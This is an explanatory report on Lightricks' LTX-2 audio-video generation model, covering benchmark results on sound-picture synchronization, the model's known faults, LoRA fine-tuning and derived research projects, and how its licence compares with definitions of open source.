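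Both cascades failed at speech. MOVA's developers report that their cascade could not produce intelligible speech, so its speech and lip scores are missing. The Wan2.2 cascade scored 53.40 for speech against LTX-2's 87.07. This fits the argument for joint generation, because a second model cannot recover the exact words from a silent video. But both cascades generated the video first. For a scripted conversation, a fairer comparison would use a cascade that generates the speech first and then a video to match it, which neither team tried.

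LTX-2's timing depends on its training as well as its design. *AVC-Reward* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared the original model with versions trained further with rewards for better-matched clips. On three sets of prompts, the original had timing errors between 0.29 and 0.42 seconds. A version rewarded for low timing error had errors below 0.1 seconds on all three.

That result alone would prove little, because a model can learn to score well on a measuring program without getting better. But Wu and colleagues trained another version with a different reward, based on individual events, and it also got below 0.1 seconds. In a blind comparison of clips from 100 prompts, ten people preferred this version to the original for both overall quality and how well the sound matched the picture. Joint generation can therefore produce much better timing than LTX-2 had at release.

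### Why synchronization scores disagree

Timing errors are comparable only within one test, because the same measuring network has produced very different results for LTX-2. The model's error was 0.451 seconds on Verse-Bench, and 0.421, 0.376 and 0.288 seconds on the three sets in the training study. The last of those sets was AVGen-Bench, and the benchmark's own paper reports 0.23 seconds.

These figures also look far worse than the sub-frame error that Lightricks claims, which means less than about 0.04 seconds. They don't quite refute that claim, because the measurement can be wrong. If the cellar clip has background music, for example, Synchformer estimates one time shift from the mixed soundtrack, although the music has no reason to match the door. AV-Align, another common measure, pairs sudden sounds with sudden movements, so it can penalize a correct sound from outside the frame. ImageBind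 compares whole clips and can fail to detect that a slamming door makes no sound if the rest of the soundtrack fits.

The older measures also depend on the assumption that the right sound is present and only its timing may be off. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Time Shifts*, point out that generated clips can also have the wrong sound at exactly the right time, such as breaking glass when a plastic cup lands on a carpet, or no sound at all when a dog barks.

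They tried to fix this by training a scoring model on human choices. They had ten models each generate a soundtrack for 2,267 real videos, then asked 20 annotators which soundtrack fitted better, collecting about 306,000 comparisons. In their test, the scoring model agreed with people on 72 percent of pairs, compared with 61 percent for Synchformer.

They used this scoring model to build SyncBench, which uses 185 prompts to compare LTX-2 with Grok 3, Vidu Q3, Wan 2.6, Veo 3.1 and Sora 2. They name Sora 2 and Veo 3.1 as the leaders and say LTX-2 has a synchronization gap. The older measures rank the six models in quite different orders on the same clips.

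That would be strong evidence against Lightricks' claim of parity if the scoring model worked equally well on fully generated clips. But the annotators had judged generated sound on real footage, whereas all six models in SyncBench generate the picture too. Wu and colleagues tested several scoring methods on 706 clips, most of them from various kinds of generation models. They checked how often each method picked the same clip of a pair as human raters did, where guessing would give 50 percent:

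| Scoring method | All pairs | Pairs with a clear difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SyncBench's scoring model | 50.2% | 55.4% |
| Synchformer timing error | 52.1% | 58.0% |
| ImageBind content match | 55.6% | 62.5% |
| AVC-Reward | 58.6% | 72.8% |
| Another human rater | 75.6% | 92.0% |

SyncBench's scoring model did no better than guessing across all pairs. The table comes from a team promoting its own method, which scored best. The team also rated overall consistency, which is broader than timing. Even so, every automatic method scored low, which is a good reason not to rank two models by a small difference on any one of them. SyncBench is weak evidence that LTX-2 trails Sora 2, especially since AVGen-Bench found the two nearly level on timing and lip sync.

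LTX-2's synchronization also varies from one attempt to the next. When Qian and colleagues generated several candidates for each scene and kept the one with the lowest timing error, the average error fell from 1.08 seconds to 0.16. For a scene that depends on a single impact, generating several versions and keeping the best may work better than adjusting the settings.

### The faults Lightricks admits

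#### Lines from the wrong person

Lightricks says that LTX-2 sometimes gives a line to the wrong character. MOVA's figure of 0.220 for speaker errors reflects only some of these mistakes, because the scoring program examines only the soundtrack. It tries every way of matching the voices to the characters and keeps the one with the fewest errors. For example, if a guard is meant to say "close the door" and a prisoner to answer "it's stuck", the score gets worse when one voice says both lines but stays perfect when the two voices swap lines completely.

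*CAST-Bench* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark, checks the picture too. It has one AI model transcribe each line and identify its speaker, and a second compare the result with the video and the cast in the prompt. In single shots, LTX-2.5's combined score for sound and speech fell from 75.8 with one speaker to 68.8 with several. That 7-point drop was the largest among the nine models in this comparison. The average drop was 3.9 points, and Veo 3.1 lost 5.7. Conversations thus remained a weak point for Lightricks two versions later, though other companies have the same problem.

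Overlapping speech is harder still to generate. Liu and colleagues found that models usually made the characters take turns, dropped a line, or had both faces mouth the same words. The models often ended long lines too early and added invented speech to short ones.

#### Invented speech and uneven languages

LTX-2's good speech score on AVGen-Bench covers both prompts that give the exact words and prompts that only imply speech, such as a scene in a busy market. Zhou and colleagues found that LTX-2 and Ovi often produced gibberish when speech was only implied. LTX-2's training captions contained word-for-word transcripts, so a prompt without written dialogue is unlike the captions it learned from. Writing the dialogue into the prompt should help, although even good models dropped words when the dialogue was long.

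There is much less outside evidence about speech in different languages. CAST-Bench covers nine languages, but 79 of its 100 speech prompts are in English or Chinese, and its leaderboard does not give separate scores for each language. For Hebrew or Polish dialogue, there is little evidence beyond Lightricks' general warning that speech is worse in less common languages.

#### Sound without speech

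MOVA's results support Lightricks' warning that LTX-2's sound is weaker when there is no speech. LTX-2 had the lowest sound clarity of any system in that test, and its content match was well below the cascade's. The MOVA paper also reports "electronic artifacts" in LTX-2's audio. The vocoder is a plausible cause, since it has to fill in part of every waveform.

On AVGen-Bench, however, LTX-2 scored higher for sound quality than Sora 2 or Veo 3.1. The score comes from Audiobox Aesthetics, a program that rates how clean and well produced a recording is, but not whether it matches the prompt. A crisp sound of breaking glass would score well even if the prompt described a plastic cup.

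LTX-2.3 seems better than LTX-2, after Lightricks cleaned up the training audio and replaced the vocoder. Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) also used Verse-Bench in *DreamX-Creator 1.0* and measured a content match of 0.308 for LTX-2.3, compared with 0.213 for LTX-2 in MOVA's test. Results from different teams are not normally comparable, but both teams also tested Ovi and got similar scores, 0.190 and 0.185, so it's likely that their set-ups differ little and that most of the gain is real.

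It is less clear whether timing improved between LTX-2 and LTX-2.3. Timing error fell from 0.451 to 0.241 seconds in the same two papers but rose from 0.23 to 0.36 in AVGen-Bench. Lip movements improved in both comparisons.

#### Drift in long clips

The clips in AVGen-Bench and CAST-Bench last around 10 seconds, so none of this evidence covers the drift that Lightricks reports after about 20 seconds. Even at that length, keeping a face the same is hard for every model. The best system on AVGen-Bench, Kling 2.6, scored only 57 out of 100. Faces changed most often when a character turned away or returned after a cut, and faces in crowds flickered and lost their shape.

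### LTX-2.3 and LTX-2.5 against the models of late 2026

CAST-Bench, published in November 2026, is the most recent broad comparison. Its 900 prompts are split evenly among nine kinds of sound source, such as animals, instruments and speech. Liu and colleagues generated every clip three times, combined up to 18 measures into a score out of 100, and reported single shots and multi-shot sequences separately.

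| Model | Weights | Single shot | Several shots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seedance 2.5 | Closed | 78.1 | 73.2 |
| Seedance 2.0 | Closed | 78.0 | 72.1 |
| MiniMax H3 | Open | 77.9 | 69.4 |
| HappyHorse 1.1 | Closed | 77.4 | 66.4 |
| Veo 3.1 | Closed | 74.5 | 56.9 |
| LTX-2.3 | Open | 73.6 | Not tested |
| LTX-2.5 | Open | 73.6 | 56.1 |
| Wan 2.7 | Closed | 70.4 | 59.8 |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | Closed | 69.8 | 60.2 |
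| Kling 3.0 | Closed | 68.7 | 57.9 |
| daVinci-MagiHuman | Open | 67.7 | Not tested |
| Ovi | Open | 62.3 | Not tested |

In CAST-Bench's single-shot tests, both LTX models come within a point of Veo 3.1 and beat the current versions of Wan and Kling. LTX-2 did worse on AVGen-Bench, where it trailed Veo 3.1 Fast by 11 points. The two benchmarks weight their measures differently, so these results can't be used to work out how much of the gap Lightricks closed. Human ratings correlated fairly well with CAST-Bench scores, at 0.83 for single shots and 0.78 for multiple shots.

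These outside tests all use Google's Veo 3.1, the successor to Veo 3, so none of them directly checks Lightricks' claim about Veo 3. CAST-Bench does not include Sora 2, so AVGen-Bench and SyncBench are the best outside comparisons with Sora 2.

#### LTX-2.5 looks better but matches its sound less well

The two LTX models have the same single-shot score but different strengths:

| Single-shot measure | LTX-2.3 | LTX-2.5 |
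| --- | --- | --- |
| Picture quality | 0.828 | 0.914 |
| Consistent faces | 29.8 | 48.3 |
| Sound quality | 6.67 | 6.99 |
| Lettering | 0.703 | 0.650 |
| Timing error, seconds (lower is better) | 0.183 | 0.294 |
| Lip offset (lower is better) | 1.11 | 3.15 |
| Match between mouth shapes and speech | 5.09 | 3.77 |

Of the 12 models, LTX-2.3 matched mouth shapes to speech best, and only Veo 3.1 had a smaller lip offset. LTX-2.5 lost much of this lip-sync accuracy but improved the picture, faces and general sound quality. LTX-2.3 may therefore be the better choice for a close-up of someone talking.

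The refinement stage may contribute to the loss. When Zhu and colleagues ran their own model's clips through LTX-2.5's refiner, the timing error rose from 0.135 to 0.217 seconds, the largest increase among the four methods they tried. Refinement changes details of the movement, so a mouth may match the sound slightly less well afterwards. But LTX-2.3 also refines its clips, so refinement can't be the whole explanation.

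#### Several shots

LTX-2.5 came last of the nine models on prompts with several shots, although Lightricks presents connected shots as one of the model's main new features. It scored 0.49 out of 1 for producing the requested number of shots, while MiniMax H3 scored 0.98. It also scored lowest for plausible motion, at 0.41, compared with its own 0.90 in single shots.

The test is demanding because its prompts ask for an average of four or five shots in a clip of about 10 seconds, which leaves little more than two seconds for each. LTX-2.5 might do better with two or three longer shots. It had the second-best score for expressing the requested emotion, and its dialogue was more accurate than Veo 3.1's. Veo's total score was less than a point higher, so it also falls short on these prompts.

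#### The strongest open rival

MiniMax H3 is the first open model in these tests to score level with the best closed ones. Zhu and colleagues compared it on Verse-Bench with LTX-2.3 and with DreamX-Creator, their own smaller open model:

| Measure | LTX-2.3 | MiniMax H3 | DreamX-Creator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | 22 billion | 33 billion | 7 billion |
| Picture quality | 0.629 | 0.643 | 0.657 |
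| Sound quality | 6.72 | 7.01 | 6.41 |
| Wrong words in speech | 11.1% | 16.2% | 12.3% |
| Lip confidence | 7.68 | 8.74 | 7.84 |
| Content match | 0.308 | 0.312 | 0.268 |
| Timing error, seconds | 0.241 | 0.271 | 0.135 |

H3's lead over LTX-2.3 is smaller here than on CAST-Bench. LTX-2.3 got more of the words right, whereas H3 scored higher for dialogue on CAST-Bench, with 0.927 to LTX-2.3's 0.887. DreamX-Creator's low timing error comes from further training that rewarded synchronization, and its developers say it is still behind both larger models on sound.

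H3 is harder to run at home than LTX-2.3. Its 33 billion parameters take 66 GB at 16 bits each, compared with 44 GB for LTX-2.3. MiniMax has also released only H3's base model, which generates video at 768p. The stage that raises the resolution to 2K runs only on MiniMax's servers, while Lightricks lets anyone download its upscaler. H3 now has the best picture and sound of the models with downloadable weights, but LTX-2.3 remains competitive for single shots with dialogue.

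## Fine-tuning LTX-2 and building on it

With LTX-2's weights and training code, users can train the model on their own footage. A theatre company, for instance, could then generate 20 clips with the same actor in the same cellar. Customers of a paid video service can change the prompt, starting image and settings, but not the model. Under the licence's conditions for derived models, researchers have also adapted LTX-2 for dubbing, live video, editing and robotics.

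### What a LoRA adds

Few users retrain all 19 billion weights. Most train a LoRA instead and leave the original weights frozen.

Take the matrix that computes the queries in one of the video stream's self-attention layers. It turns the 4,096 numbers of a token into another 4,096, so it has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights. LoRA leaves this matrix, W, as it is and adds two thin ones, A and B. For a token x, the layer's output becomes

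y = Wx + (α / r) · B(Ax)

1. W processes the token exactly as before.
2. A reduces the token's 4,096 numbers to r numbers, for example 32. This number r is the rank of the LoRA.
3. B expands the 32 numbers back to 4,096.
4. The layer multiplies the result by a fixed scale, α/r, and adds it to the output of W.

B contains only zeros at first, so the model starts out unchanged, and training then adjusts A and B. Together they have 2 × 4,096 × r weights:

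| Rank | Added weights in this layer | Share of W | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 | 262,144 | 1.6% | Robot videos |
| 64 | 524,288 | 3.1% | Copying a camera movement |
| 128 | 1,048,576 | 6.3% | Dubbing and editing |
| 384 | 3,145,728 | 18.8% | Lightricks' eight-step speed-up, judging by its file name |

A low rank restricts the change to a few patterns, which is often enough for a new face or drawing style because the model can already generate faces and styles in general. A LoRA with rank 32 in every attention and feed-forward matrix of both streams has about 308 million weights. Its file is roughly 0.6 GB, compared with 38 GB for the transformer, so the theatre company could keep one for each actor. The software can add the product of B and A to W before generation, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original.

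The larger saving is in memory during training. For every weight it changes, the usual training method also stores a gradient and two running averages. At 16 bits each, the model's weights take 38 GB, so full fine-tuning would need 4 × 38 = 152 GB before counting activations. A rank-32 LoRA stores these three extra values only for its own weights, so the total is about 40 GB.

### Hardware, footage and time

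LTX's *Quick Start* recommends a card with 80 GB of VRAM for training. It also provides settings for 32 GB cards, such as the RTX 5090, that reduce memory use, partly by storing weights at eight bits. The trainer runs only on Linux. Many people who can generate clips at home will therefore have to rent a GPU to train a LoRA with the official settings.

The simplest kind of training requires only videos with captions. A script encodes the pictures, sound and captions once and saves the results, so the trainer doesn't repeat this work at every step. Other scripts split long footage into scenes and write the captions. People who move from LTX-2.3 to LTX-2.5 have to encode their captions again because the text encoder has changed. The script skips existing files by default, so they need to use a new folder or set it to overwrite the old files.

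The guide sets no minimum number of clips, and the number needed depends heavily on the task. One of the robotics models described below was trained on 845 recordings, and the editing model on about 103,000 examples.

Lightricks states on the model card that training for motion, style or likeness "can take less than an hour in many settings". Likeness here includes voice, so this also makes it easy to copy real people. Lightricks doesn't specify the hardware, but the claim is plausible for an H100, on which one run of the transformer took 1.22 seconds with 14,080 video tokens. The example in LTX's guide uses clips of 49 frames at 960 × 544 pixels. Each clip has only 3,570 tokens, so a run should take about a quarter of a second. A training step also has to work backwards through the network to find the corrections, which might bring it to one second. An hour would then be enough for about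 3,600 steps and cost around $5 at the rental price given earlier.

Training takes longer for harder tasks. One released version of *LTX-Video 2.3 22B — IC-LoRA*, an add-on that copies the camera movement of another video, was trained for 14,000 steps on rented 96 GB GPUs.

Choosing the settings used to require some expertise. LTX has since added an assistant that works inside a coding agent such as Claude Code. Users describe what they want the model to learn, and the assistant inspects the footage and the graphics card, writes the captions and settings, and starts the training. According to LTX, it asks for approval before any step that requires heavy computation.

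### Following a reference video

An ordinary LoRA changes what the model tends to generate, while an in-context LoRA, or IC-LoRA, makes it follow a reference video. NVIDIA's Blender workflow used depth maps only for the first and last frames. With a depth video as the reference, a user can set the position of an object, such as a cellar door, in every frame.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *JAVEDIT*, a paper on video editing, explain how the reference enters LTX-2.3:

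1. The VAE encodes the reference into tokens. If it has the same size and length as the cellar clip, there are 14,080 of them.
2. The software joins these tokens to the noisy tokens of the new clip in one long sequence.
3. It marks the reference tokens as clean by setting their noise level to 0, and gives them the same positions in space and time as the matching tokens of the new clip.
4. The model denoises only the new clip.

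Because the positions match, the model can easily link a token for the door's edge at second 2 to the reference token for the same place and moment. Training uses pairs, such as a normal clip and its depth video, and counts errors only in the generated clip. The mechanism is the same for depth, body poses and edges except for the training pairs. Lightricks introduced IC-LoRA training with the older LTX-Video in July 2025. For LTX-2, it offers ready-made IC-LoRAs for depth, poses and edges, and another that adds detail.

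The reference doubles the number of video tokens, so a step for the cellar clip would take about 2.4 times as long, according to the formula from the comparison with Wan2.2.

Other methods may follow a reference more accurately. *MMControl* (2026) compares its system with AVControl, which trains a separate IC-LoRA for each type of control. On 60 samples, MMControl's average error was 4.52 for depth and 3.07 for poses, compared with 11.49 and 7.57 for AVControl. MMControl's developers ran this test, so an independent repeat would be useful.

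### Sound for a finished video, or video for a finished soundtrack

If a film-maker has silent footage of the ferry and needs the sounds of the engine, wind and spray, the video VAE turns the footage into 14,080 clean tokens, and the software starts the 126 audio tokens from pure noise. Both streams run at every step, but the software updates only the audio tokens. These draw on the video in all 48 blocks, so the splash can come when the spray hits the deck. To generate video for a finished soundtrack, the software uses clean audio tokens and starts the video tokens from noise.

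Separate latents make this possible, as HaCohen and colleagues point out, because the software can hold one medium fixed.

The current trainer works on the same principle. For each medium, the user chooses whether the model generates it or receives it as a fixed input, and can add conditions such as a first frame or a mask. Previously, the trainer had only two modes, text-to-video and video-to-video. Users can also mix tasks in one run, for example by supplying the first frame for half of the clips to train image-to-video and text-to-video together.

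Using LTX-2 only for sound takes a lot of compute, because all the video tokens still pass through the 14-billion-parameter video stream at every step. *OmniForcing* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists MMAudio, the sound model in MOVA's cascade, at about 0.1 billion parameters. A model that small may well be the better choice for footsteps and splashes. LTX-2 makes more sense when someone in the footage speaks, because the prompt can supply the exact words.

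### Dubbing

*JUST-DUB-IT* (Chen, Ken Korem and colleagues, 2026) uses LTX-2 to dub videos into other languages. The user supplies the translated text, and the model generates the new speech and lip movements together. The researchers, most of them at Lightricks, trained a rank-128 IC-LoRA for 2,000 steps with the original video and sound as the reference.

The main difficulty was getting training data. Nobody has recordings of a person saying the same line in two languages with identical movements, so the researchers had LTX-2 make them. It first generated clips in which a speaker switches language halfway, for example from English to French. The researchers then erased the voice and lips in one half and had the model fill them in using the language of the other half, with that other half as a guide to how the speaker sounds in that language.

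Because LTX-2 compresses video heavily, its encoder spreads information about the lips into the latents for the jaw and cheeks. Erasing only the lip latents let the model recover the old movements, so the researchers had to measure how far the information spread and erase that whole area.

They tested the result on 50 difficult clips with profile views, covered mouths and cartoon characters. JUST-DUB-IT produced a video every time, while two lip-sync programs managed 80 and 74 percent because they could not always find a face. The comparison with two voice-cloning programs is more mixed:

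| Measure | JUST-DUB-IT | CosyVoice | OpenVoice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error in length, seconds | 0.05 | 1.96 | 1.99 |
| Match with the original's loudness over time | 0.815 | 0.478 | 0.501 |
| Similarity to the original voice | 0.558 | 0.617 | 0.361 |
| Wrong words | 27.4% | 15.7% | 6.3% |

The dubbed speech fits the scene much better, but more than a quarter of the words are wrong. Chen and colleagues say that LTX-2's own abilities limit both word accuracy and voice similarity. Even so, 25 people who compared 18 clips preferred the team's results to those of LatentSync, one of the lip-sync programs, and HeyGen, a commercial service.

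### Real-time generation

To let people watch a clip while the model is still generating it, Su and colleagues retrained LTX-2 to produce one second at a time, using only what came before. They worked in three stages on 32 GPUs:

1. They trained the model to use far fewer denoising steps.
2. They blocked attention to later seconds and trained the model to work without it.
3. They had the model continue from its own output during training, so that it learned to correct its mistakes instead of building on them.

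Training broke down in the second stage because of the unequal numbers of tokens. One second of their low-resolution video has 1,152 video tokens but only 25 audio tokens, so early in a clip an audio token had very few others to take information from. The researchers solved this by adding 16 learned tokens that every audio token can always use. *Omni-LiveAvatar* (2026), a later paper on streaming avatars, instead attributes the problem to the training recipe, because the second stage uses targets that do not match what the model is learning to do.

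A five-second clip at 480p took 5.7 seconds to generate instead of 197, and the first part was ready after 0.7 seconds. The model generates about 25 frames per second on a single GPU, fast enough to keep up with playback. The timing error hardly changed, from 0.384 to 0.392 seconds, but the score for how well the content of the sound and picture match fell from 0.318 to 0.269.

The 35-fold speed-up is relative to the full LTX-2. Much of it must come from using fewer steps, which Lightricks' distilled model does too. Viewers can also start watching almost immediately, which is the more important gain.

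### Editing by instruction

The editing model in *JAVEDIT* takes a video and a written instruction, such as "move the speaker to a rainy forest", and changes both the picture and the sound. It is LTX-2.3 with a rank-128 LoRA. The researchers built the training examples with a chain of other AI models, including one that replaced the background and another that generated the matching noise. AI agents then inspected samples and repaired the chain's code. People checked 1,000 examples and found that three rounds of repairs had raised the share of acceptable ones from 36 to 83 percent.

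The model beat its rivals on five of six measures. Its synchronization score was 26 percent better than the score of the best method that edits the picture first and adds sound afterwards, which supports the case for joint generation. But all the training examples involve people, so the results are weak evidence of how well the model would swap a barking dog for a cat. If the check was representative, about one in six training examples was still faulty.

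### Robotics

Farbman hopes that robotics companies will build on LTX's models. A robot has to predict what will happen if it moves its arm, and a video model predicts what the next frames will look like. He told Globes that LTX spends about $50 million a year on training, more than most startups can afford, and that startups could instead adapt its model to their own data.

*Simulator-as-Proxy World Model for Robot Manipulation* (Liao, Huo et al., 2026) tested LTX-2.3 in this role. A simple simulator calculates how a robot arm and the objects it grips will move, and draws a rough video. An IC-LoRA then uses that video as a reference to generate a realistic one. The generated arm followed its commands well. Its outline overlapped with the real arm's by 0.78 out of 1, compared with at most 0.69 for models without a simulator.

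The objects were less reliable. In one test, the researchers froze a cup in the simulation while the arm moved as if to lift it. A model that follows the reference should leave the cup on the table. With rigid objects, LTX-2.3 showed a lift in 57 percent of normal clips and 49 percent of clips where the object was frozen. MiniMax H3, trained on the same recordings, dropped from 42 to 10 percent. LTX-2.3 apparently bases the lift on the arm's movement and largely ignores the simulated cup, which is a serious fault for a company that wants to know whether a grip will fail.

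On one A100, LTX-2.3 took about five and a half minutes per clip and H3 took 26, though H3 generated more frames.

Liao and colleagues suspect that H3 did better because it learned to follow reference videos in its original training, whereas LTX-2.3 learned this only during fine-tuning. The dubbing project's results offer some support. Without the project's LoRA, LTX-2 mostly reproduced the original speech and got 98 percent of the words wrong on the difficult clips.

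### Work that depends on access to the weights

All four projects retrained the model, which requires the weights. Other projects need access to its internal workings. *The Attention Triangle in Audio-Video Models* (2026) compares LTX-2 with and without its audio stream, and changes the attention between text, sound and picture to direct a sound to the intended source. *AV-GRPO* (2026) uses reinforcement learning. LTX-2.3 generates eight clips for a prompt, and training favours the ones that score best. The method updates the video and audio streams in turn, and a single machine with eight 80 GB processors was enough even for full fine-tuning.

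Researchers can now choose other open models for such work. Hu and Liu (2026), in *Decoupled Adaptation, Joint Alteration*, built their editing system on MiniMax H3 and took some of their training examples from JAVEDIT's dataset. H3 could already change the picture on request but usually kept the original sound. Hu and Liu trained additional weights for only the audio tokens, using about 7,000 sound-only examples and 600 with video. The score for sound edits rose from 0.067 to 0.465 out of 1, with less than a tenth as many examples as JAVEDIT used.

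## What the licence allows, and whether LTX-2 is open source

Individuals and small companies can use LTX-2 for free, even for paid work, but a company with annual revenue of $10 million or more needs a paid licence. That condition alone means LTX-2 is not open source under the standard definition, which requires a licence to give everyone the same rights, so "open weights" is the accurate term. Lightricks has not released the training data, and public statements conflict about where it came from.

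### Who has to pay

Lightricks lets anyone below the threshold run, modify and share LTX-2 for free, but the licence forbids certain uses. The terms cover the weights, code and documentation.

The threshold applies to the combined revenue of all companies under common control, which means ownership of more than half the voting or ownership interests, or the power to direct management. LTX confirms that total revenue counts, not just revenue from the product that uses the model. GamesBeat gave the limit as $10 million in annual recurring revenue, which usually means income from subscriptions. A film studio that charges by the project could earn $50 million a year, almost none of it recurring, and still have to pay under the licence.

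A company over the limit that uses LTX-2 commercially without a paid licence owes the fee it should have paid, plus damages of twice that amount. If the fee for the period was $50,000, the total would be $150,000. Lightricks sets the fee and has no uniform price, so a company can't calculate in advance how much it would owe. Lightricks can also end the licence by written notice after any breach, and the user must then delete every copy.

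The agreement is unclear about how the two sides would settle a dispute. One clause gives New York's courts exclusive jurisdiction, but another requires arbitration for all disputes.

### Fine-tuned models, competing products and training

The licence defines derivatives of LTX-2 broadly, including fine-tuned weights such as LoRAs, models that use LTX-2's architecture, and models trained on LTX-2's output to perform similarly. Anyone who distributes a derivative must use the same licence and pass on its restrictions. The licence doesn't require anyone to publish a derivative, so a studio can keep a LoRA private, but the studio cannot claim exclusive ownership in a way that restricts the rights the licence grants.

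Two of the forbidden uses limit ordinary business, and both apply to companies of any size:

- Nobody may use LTX-2 in a product that directly competes with Lightricks' commercial products, or aims to replace them, without a separate licence.
- Commercial users may not use LTX-2 or its output to train other AI models, except for permitted derivatives.

These rules are stricter than Farbman suggested when he told Globes that companies with less than $10 million in revenue "can use the model for any purpose". A website that turns prompts into clips does much the same as Lightricks' own API, so it might count as a competitor whatever its revenue. The licence can't forbid every online service, because it expressly allows people to host LTX-2 for others. But it doesn't define when a service becomes a competitor, so a founder planning such a website would be wise to check before building it.

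The training rule could matter a great deal in robotics. A company may fine-tune LTX-2 to predict how a robot arm will move, because the result is a derivative. But the January text appears to forbid the company from using clips of warehouse accidents generated by LTX-2 to train a separate camera system that it sells. Yet LTX's *Official AI Information* (2026), a page written for AI assistants, lists synthetic data for vehicles and drones among the intended uses of LTX-2.5's base model. Customers who plan to train other systems on generated clips should check whether their licence permits it.

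### A small studio and a start-up with a large owner

An independent animation studio with $2 million in annual revenue could train a LoRA on its own cartoon fox and use it to make an advertisement for a bank. The studio would pay nothing for the licence, and Lightricks would claim no rights in the finished clip. Even if the bank had billions in revenue, it probably wouldn't need a licence, because it would receive a video and never run the model.

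If the bank wanted the LoRA to make more fox clips itself, the studio could hand it over under the LTX-2 licence, but the bank would need a paid licence to use it. The studio would need Lightricks' permission to launch a general video generator that competes with Lightricks' own. It would also have to start paying for a licence once its annual revenue reached $10 million. The LTX-2 licence doesn't specify which 12 months count or give a grace period.

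A start-up with $500,000 in revenue is over the threshold if a media group with $400 million in revenue owns 60 percent of it. If the group owns only 30 percent and cannot direct the management, the group's revenue does not count. Between these cases, the answer depends on the investment contract. An investor with 45 percent of the shares and the right to choose the managers would probably have control, and the start-up would then have to count the revenue of that investor's other companies.

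#### Research and internal tests

Read literally, the January licence requires large organizations to pay for any use. Most universities have budgets above $10 million, so a researcher at a public university in Japan asked about this on Hugging Face. In *Clarification on LTX-2 Community License applicability to a public university*, the LTX team replied that non-commercial academic research is free whatever the institution's budget, and that volunteers in a supervised experiment may operate the model. The university would have to pay if the work moved into production, earned money, served end users or helped train a commercial model.

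Companies have received a looser answer. In the forum thread *Clarification about small internal previs / R&D usage*, centerV asked whether four or five employees of a larger company could use LTX-2.3 to plan camera movements and try out ideas. centerV was first referred to the licensing team, then told that such work generally needs no licence. A short forum reply offers much less protection than a contract, so a large company should get written confirmation from the licensing team.

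### How the terms have changed

Lightricks' licences became more restrictive as its models improved. Its March 2025 licence for a version of LTX-Video (*ltx-video-2b-v0.9.5.license.txt*) granted free and irrevocable rights, subject to rules against harmful use. Lightricks added the $10 million threshold the next month. In ScanCode LicenseDB's copy of that April licence, larger companies are "eligible" to obtain a paid licence. By January 2026, the wording had changed to "required".

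LTX-2 has two licence texts with the same date, the Community License and the "Open Weights License 0.X". Lightricks applies the second to versions released since 23 October 2025, when it announced the model. Both have the same threshold, damages and restrictions, and they differ mainly in how they treat the code. The Community License defines LTX-2 to include the code, so the duty to pass on the use restrictions covers both the model and the code. The Open Weights License treats the code separately and exempts it from that duty.

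LTX-2.5 came with a new version of the licence, the LTX-2.x Community License of 11 August 2026. According to Dowling's *LTX-2.5 (distilled)*, it lets large organizations use the model for free for a defined "Non-Commercial Purpose". The contract now includes roughly what the LTX team told the Japanese university.

LTX calls the new licensing "more permissive" and attributes this to fewer restrictive dependencies on other companies. It doesn't name them, but the most likely one is Gemma 3, which comes with Google's own terms of use and which LTX-2.5 replaces with Gemma 4. The new terms look stricter about sharing fine-tuned models. Lightricks warns on the model card that transferring one may require a paid licence, whereas the January text let small companies share derivatives without charge. The animation studio should therefore check whether it needs a paid licence before it gives the bank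 a LoRA for LTX-2.5. Downloading is also less open, because users must now share their contact details and agree to receive advertising.

### Measured against the definitions of open source

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit, maintains the most widely accepted definition of open-source software. Under that definition, a licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the software, and it may not discriminate against people, groups or fields of activity. Companies may charge for open-source software, but they can't reserve free use for small businesses. LTX-2's licence doesn't meet the definition because of its revenue threshold, its ban on competing products and its limits on particular uses.

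In October 2024 the OSI added a definition for AI. Users must be free to use the system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. The developer must also release the weights, the code for training and running the system, and information about the training data. The data can stay private, but the information must be detailed enough for a skilled person to build a roughly equivalent system.

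LTX-2 meets the requirement for weights but only partly meets the one for code, because the published trainer is for fine-tuning and does not reproduce the original training. It does not meet the requirements for freedom to use the system for any purpose or for information about the data.

Wan2.2 has a much simpler licence. Alibaba released it under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that the OSI has approved.

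| | LTX-2, January 2026 | Wan2.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free commercial use | Below $10 million in annual revenue | Any company |
| Competing products | Only with a separate licence | Allowed |
| Commercial training of other models | Only for permitted derivatives | Allowed |
| Licence for modified versions | The same licence | The developer's choice, if the original notices stay |
| Duration | Lightricks can end it after a breach | Irrevocable copyright licence |

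The start-up owned by the media group could therefore use Wan2.2 for free from its first day. For such a company, that may outweigh LTX-2's speed and sound. Wan2.2 probably doesn't meet the OSI's definition of open-source AI either, since Alibaba has not released the training data or described it in enough detail for others to rebuild the model. But the parts Alibaba did release are open source, unlike the released parts of LTX-2.

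#### Pages that give the wrong licence

The daily.dev article *The Open-Source Bet on AI Video Nobody's Talking About* calls LTX-2 "fully open-source" and gives its licence as Apache 2.0. That is wrong, and a company with $50 million in revenue that relied on it could owe three times the normal fee. LTX itself says the licence is "not Apache 2.0", but still labels it an "open source license".

### The case for calling it open, and the case against

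Lightricks bases its argument mainly on what people can do with the model. When announcing the release, Johnson wrote that other companies were making more of their creative tools available only through paid APIs, while LTX-2 was "fully inspectable and adaptable". The company says researchers can try new designs, developers can adapt the model to their own fields, and each add-on makes it more useful to everyone else. Farbman adds in *LTX and the Democratization of Creative Production* that studios can keep unreleased material on their own computers and that outsiders can test the company's claims.

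Much of this has proved true. Researchers have built dubbing, editing and real-time systems on LTX-2, and the most useful comparisons of its quality come from people who downloaded it. Customers of Sora 2 and Veo 3 could not download those models or build on them in the same way.

The argument against calling LTX-2 open source is that its licence doesn't guarantee users the rights that the term implies. Users lose their rights if their company grows, if a large group buys it or if Lightricks decides that their product is a competitor. ScanCode LicenseDB, a public catalogue of software licences, lists the LTX-2 licence under "Proprietary Free", its category for software that costs nothing but remains under the owner's control.

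The European Open Source AI Index, an academic database that rates how open AI models are, reached a similar verdict on the older LTX-Video. It credits Lightricks with releasing weights, training code and good documentation, but found no explicit description of the data sources, no peer-reviewed paper and no OSI-approved licence. The entry's summary wrongly attributes the model to Alibaba, but its assessment of the licence is correct.

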